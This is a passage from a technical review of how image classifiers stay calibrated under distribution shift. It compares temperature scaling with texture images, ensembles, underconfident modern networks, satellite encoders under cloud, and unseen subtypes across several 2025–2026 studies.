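Even on ID images, averaging two calibrated networks does not always give a calibrated ensemble. If there are two equally common classes and the networks' outputs are independent within each class, Bayes' theorem makes the correct probabilities proportional to the product of the two networks' probabilities. When both networks give "cat" 0.8, the products are 0.64 for "cat" and 0.04 for the other class, so the correct probability of "cat" is 0.94, but the average is 0.8. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the gap will usually be smaller. Engineers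 can correct it by fitting one more temperature to the averaged probabilities on held-out ID images, which leaves the ensemble's predicted classes unchanged.

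## Independent comparisons across realistic shifts

Researchers who propose a recalibration method usually also choose its test data and baselines. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare existing methods without proposing one of their own. They cover medical scans, satellite images, wildlife and everyday photographs, and their results differ on whether standard temperature scaling helps at all under shift.

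### Eight tasks and 420 networks

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight tasks. The table lists the image sources for seven of them. The eighth, Entity30, has the same design as Living17 but has 30 classes.

| Task | ID images | Calibration images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR | CheXpert X-rays | 23,086 | 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR |
| RETINA | EyePACS photographs | 10,715 | Messidor (1,744) and Aptos (3,662) |
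| EMBED | One scanner's 2D mammograms | 43,055 | Five other scanners, and another image type from the same one (498 to 108,369 each) |
| CameLyon | Hospitals 1 to 3 | 30,244 | Hospitals 4 (34,904) and 5 (85,054) |
| iCam | Training locations | 7,314 | Other locations (14,961 and 42,791) |
| Living17 | Some subpopulations of each class | 6,630 | Other subpopulations (1,700) |
| DomainNet | Photographs | 24,182 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches (14,604 to 51,750 each) |

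For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six kinds of network from random weights with each of five training losses, which makes 240 networks. The other 180 started from foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which are large networks already trained on broad image collections. The researchers fine-tuned four of these models for each everyday-image task and five for each medical one, again with all five losses.

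The losses were cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. Roschewitz and colleagues used the same smoothing and regularisation strengths for every task. They chose these strengths by average in-distribution calibration, so no labels from shifted data influenced the choice.

The recalibration methods include temperature scaling, energy-based calibration (EBS) and two forms of isotonic regression, IRM and IROVaTS. IRM fits a single increasing function for all classes and keeps the predicted class. IROVaTS combines a separate function for each class with ensemble temperature scaling, and can change the predicted class. The study presents its calibration errors mostly as plots, so the direction of its results is clearer than their exact size.

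### Giving every method the same unrelated images

To separate the effect of the energy formula in EBS from that of its unrelated images, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same images, photographs of textures, to the other methods too, and also tested EBS without them. Temperature scaling with unrelated images works as follows:

1. Collect about a tenth as many textures as there are ID calibration images.
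2. Label every texture with the uniform vector, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.
3. Fit one temperature by cross-entropy on the ID images and textures together.
4. Use this temperature for every later image.

Textures can only raise the temperature. With β = 1/T, the derivative of a texture's loss is

Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − (1/K) Σⱼ zⱼ

The probabilities in the first term give more weight to larger logits, so the first term is never below the plain average in the second. Lowering β (raising T) therefore always reduces the loss.

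To see the size of the effect in the two-camera example, suppose the network is as confident on textures as on clean images, with a margin of 4.

| Textures per 100 clean images | T | Confidence on clean images (accuracy 0.90) | Confidence on shifted images (accuracy 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 3.36 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The textures contain no information about the worse camera. They raise T by an amount that depends on how many there are and how confident the network is about them. If the margin on textures were only 1, ten of them would raise T to just 1.85.

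Even so, across all eight tasks with real shifts, methods that used textures were the best calibrated on shifted images, by both ECE and Brier score and with every training loss. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent of them and did at least as well as EBS. The energy formula therefore added no clear benefit beyond the extra images.

The textures helped even in tasks where they did not closely resemble the images, which makes sense if their main effect is to raise the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the network's features for textures, ID images and shifted images, and found textures much closer to the other images in some tasks than in others.

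### How strong the statistical evidence is

For each of the 48 pairs of task and network trained from scratch, Roschewitz and colleagues ranked all the combinations of training loss and recalibration method by calibration error. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than expected by chance, and a Nemenyi test to identify which pairs of combinations differed.

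On shifted images, methods with textures differed significantly from those without. Among methods that all used textures, there was no significant difference.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The Nemenyi test becomes stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With 45 combinations and 48 rows, for example, two average ranks would have to differ by about ten places to be significant. The rows aren't independent either, because six networks share each task's test images, so the evidence comes more from eight tasks than from 48 separate trials.

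The share of textures is another weakness. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best share varied between tasks. They chose 10% because, for most methods and tasks, no other share they tried was better on both ID and shifted images. But making this comparison required the labels of the shifted images, so the choice leaks some information from the test. The leak is probably small, since they used the same share for all eight tasks. Still, 10% may not be right for a new task.

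### What the gain costs

Using textures often made calibration worse on ID images, and substantially worse on some ID test sets. Roschewitz and colleagues saw a trade-off between ID and shifted calibration on five of the eight tasks (Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR). This is expected when a single temperature is raised for all images. In the example above, ten textures lower the shifted error by about four points and raise the clean error by about four.

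IROVaTS, the only one of these methods that can change accuracy, tended to lower balanced accuracy on both ID and shifted images. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies within each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. A rare class has few calibration images for fitting its function, which may explain part of the drop.

Adding density-aware calibration (DAC), which raises the temperature for images far from the training data, had mixed effects. It substantially lowered calibration error on the EMBED mammograms, worsened calibration under shift on CameLyon when combined with EBS or IROVaTS, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and CXR. In the original experiments on corrupted images, DAC lowered the average error for all 12 networks. One possible reason for the difference is that a corruption such as heavy noise moves an image's features far from those of the training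 images, while a new kind of animal in a sharp photograph may not.

### Training losses and pretraining

Without any recalibration, networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE on shifted data on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained with cross-entropy. Neither technique alone was as consistent.

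The special losses no longer consistently beat cross-entropy once both were recalibrated, whether by temperature scaling or another method, and balanced accuracy was similar for all the losses. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that someone who will recalibrate anyway doesn't need a special loss. When recalibration is impossible, the combined loss is a reasonable substitute, since its ECE under shift did not differ significantly from that of the methods with textures.

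Starting from a foundation model helped more reliably. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, especially by Brier score, which also reflects their higher accuracy. Size does not explain the difference, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a ViT-Base that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one trained from scratch. Textures still helped the fine-tuned networks. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration, averaged over ID and shifted images, on six of the eight tasks.

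### Why the advice reverses for ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks chosen at random from those they had trained. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whatever the recalibration method. But adding textures to the calibration set often made their calibration worse on shifted images from RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and even more so on in-distribution images.

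A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence when the networks disagree. Suppose each member has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85% on ID images. The ensemble's mean confidence is at most 0.85, but its accuracy is usually above 85%, so it is underconfident. On shifted images, the same drop in confidence offsets some of the overconfidence. Textures lower confidence again, so the total correction can be too large.

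This is also why the order of the steps matters. Fitting one temperature after averaging removes the ensemble's underconfidence on ID images, which protects it under shift. In the experiments, scaling each member before averaging always gave lower shifted ECE than scaling the ensemble afterwards, but scaling afterwards gave lower ID error on five tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting an ordinary temperature for each member, without textures, and then averaging. Their best overall results came from doing this with fine-tuned foundation models.

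### Networks that start out underconfident

All methods that raise the temperature assume the network is overconfident on shifted images. Hekler and colleagues found that this is often untrue of some recent networks. They compared ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA with three older designs (ResNet, ViT and the Swin Transformer) on ImageNet. They fitted each recalibration method on 10% of the validation images and excluded corrupted copies of those images from the tests.

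The newer networks were more accurate but underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for ViT. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

The unscaled newer networks became better calibrated as corruption grew. They had been underconfident, and their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which narrowed the gap between the two. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, where their ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on the original images, whereas the older networks' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

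Multiplying every logit by 0.3 turns the two-camera example into a case of this kind. The margins become 1.2 on clean images and 0.9 on shifted ones, while the accuracies stay at 0.90 and 0.70.

| Temperature | Clean: confidence | Clean: ECE | Shifted: confidence | Shifted: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (best for clean) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
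| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

The standard fit chooses a temperature of 0.55, which sharpens the probabilities and raises the calibration error on the shifted set from 1 point to 14. Raising the temperature back towards 1 undoes this increase, but raising it to 2 makes the network underconfident on both sets. Setting the temperature well above 1 because the images have changed would therefore worsen this network's calibration. ConvNeXt is especially vulnerable to this mistake because its unscaled confidence stayed too low even under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues did not test raised temperatures, so it is unknown how much this would harm their networks.

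With the standard fit, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5, and all the other recalibration methods also raised it at those severities. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but raised its ECE on ImageNet-A, and it helped ResNet and ViT on both sets. After recalibration, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift.

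More flexible methods lost their advantage over temperature scaling as the shift grew. On clean ImageNet, IRM and a method that fits smooth curves had lower ECE than temperature scaling on every network, but for ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling was better than both.

The underconfidence seems to come from training more than from architecture. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ResNet and ViT on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and tested them on 15 corruptions. ECE rose with classification error for all four networks, as it usually does. They suggest that extensive pretraining on similar images causes the unusual behaviour on ImageNet. If so, a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on a hospital's own scans is unlikely to become better calibrated under shift.

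### Satellite images under cloud

Standard temperature scaling fails most clearly on satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear layer on top to predict the classes.

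The study used four classification datasets and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. It fitted the temperature on 400 clean images for each encoder and dataset. The table gives the average ECE of the two main groups.

| Encoders pretrained on | Clean, no scaling | Cloud severity 3, no scaling | Cloud severity 3, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 3.4% | 40.0% | 40.3% |
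| Everyday photographs | 3.8% | 24.1% | 25.1% |

Temperature scaling had almost no effect on average because the clean networks needed little correction, so most fitted temperatures were probably close to 1. It had larger effects on some encoders, lowering the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, by 6.6 points and raising that of Swin-Tiny by 6.9. It raised ECE for ten of the 16 encoders.

Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of the encoders on clean images (6.4%) but the lowest at cloud severity 3 without scaling (9%). It was probably underconfident on clean images, like the newer ImageNet networks. Clean calibration was a poor predictor of calibration on cloudy images for the other encoders too. Kendall's τ between the clean and cloudy ECE rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and values near 0 mean they are unrelated.

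Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model that averages over many possible functions from features to classes. This change roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at comparable accuracy, but raised clean ECE from about 3.6% to 10.8%. A single higher temperature would also lower ECE under cloud and raise it on clean images, so a fair test would compare the Gaussian process with a temperature that raises clean ECE to the same 10.8%, which the study does not do.

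Ensembles helped less than in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues. An ensemble of five linear layers lowered ECE at cloud severity 3 by 2.4 points on average, but most of the error remained. Its members used the same fixed encoder, so they received the same features and their predictions could differ only slightly. The result therefore doesn't contradict the larger gains from ensembles of separately trained networks.

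Recalibration could not have made these classifiers usable, because average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. Rejecting the least confident tenth of the images barely improved accuracy at the highest severities, because confidence no longer separated right predictions from wrong ones. The study used synthetic clouds and did not fine-tune the encoders, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other satellite systems.

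### New subtypes of known classes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift that leaves image quality unchanged. A network learns broad classes from some of their subtypes and is then tested on others. For example, it may learn "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes and then be tested on a ship.

They fitted each recalibration method on held-out images of the familiar subtypes. The table gives ECE for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

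| Task | Familiar subtypes: no scaling | Temperature scaling | New subtypes: no scaling | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet classes | 2.5% | 1.4% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| Living17 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 19.6% | 25.3% |
| 26 man-made classes | 4.4% | 1.6% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| 25 orders in iNaturalist | 10.3% | 1.4% | 19.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

Temperature scaling removed 18% to 57% of the calibration error on new subtypes without increasing it on familiar ones. Vector scaling did slightly better on the ImageNet classes and clearly worse on the other three tasks. Temperature scaling could have done much better with labels for the new subtypes, since a single temperature fitted on them removed most of the remaining error.

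Su and colleagues then compared new subtypes with ordinary corruption. They applied 15 corruptions to images of familiar subtypes and estimated how severe each would have to be to reduce accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. For the same drop in accuracy, corruption lowered the ResNet-50's mean confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Networks therefore became more overconfident on clear pictures of unfamiliar subtypes than on corrupted pictures of familiar ones. A method tuned to correct confidence on corrupted images may correct it too little on new subtypes.

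Per-image temperature rules have a related problem, because they need a signal that the images have changed. The network's energy ranked a new-subtype image as more unusual than a familiar one in about 70% of pairs on Living17 but only 56% on iNaturalist (chance is 50%). Distance to the training features did slightly worse than chance on all four tasks. This does not test DAC directly, because DAC uses distances at several layers, but it fits Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that DAC hardly changed calibration on Living17.

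### Why the results for temperature scaling differ

Standard temperature scaling improved calibration on new subtypes, made no difference on average under cloud, and worsened EVA's calibration under corruption. The fitted temperature explains most of this pattern. As in the two-camera example, temperature scaling reduces overconfidence under shift only if the network is already overconfident on familiar images.

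| Network and shift | State on familiar images | Fitted temperature | Effect on shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new iNaturalist species | Overconfident by 10 points | 1.65 | 19.3% to 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, new ImageNet subtypes | Overconfident by 2 points | 1.2 | 21.7% to 17.8% |
| Satellite encoders, cloud severity 3 | ECE of 3.4% | Probably close to 1 | 40.0% to 40.3% |
| EVA, corruption severity 5 | Underconfident | Below 1 | Up by 3.4 points |

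Engineers know the fitted temperature before they see any shifted images. A temperature below 1 may make calibration worse under shift, so engineers should compare the scaled and unscaled networks on a few labelled shifted images before using it. If the temperature is close to 1, scaling will do almost nothing to protect against miscalibration under shift, even if the network looks well calibrated on clean images.

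Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Su and colleagues' results also support pretraining. On their ImageNet task, starting from pretrained weights reduced the difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes from 19.2 points to 12.8. Lehmann and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they compared only pretrained encoders. Encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs under every corruption and severity, but the two groups also differed in architecture and size.

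The evidence that textures help is weaker, because only Roschewitz and colleagues tested them on natural shifts. Textures would also raise the temperature of an underconfident network, which should help as long as the new temperature stays below the best one for the shifted images. Under heavy cloud, however, a modest increase would leave most of a 40-point error.
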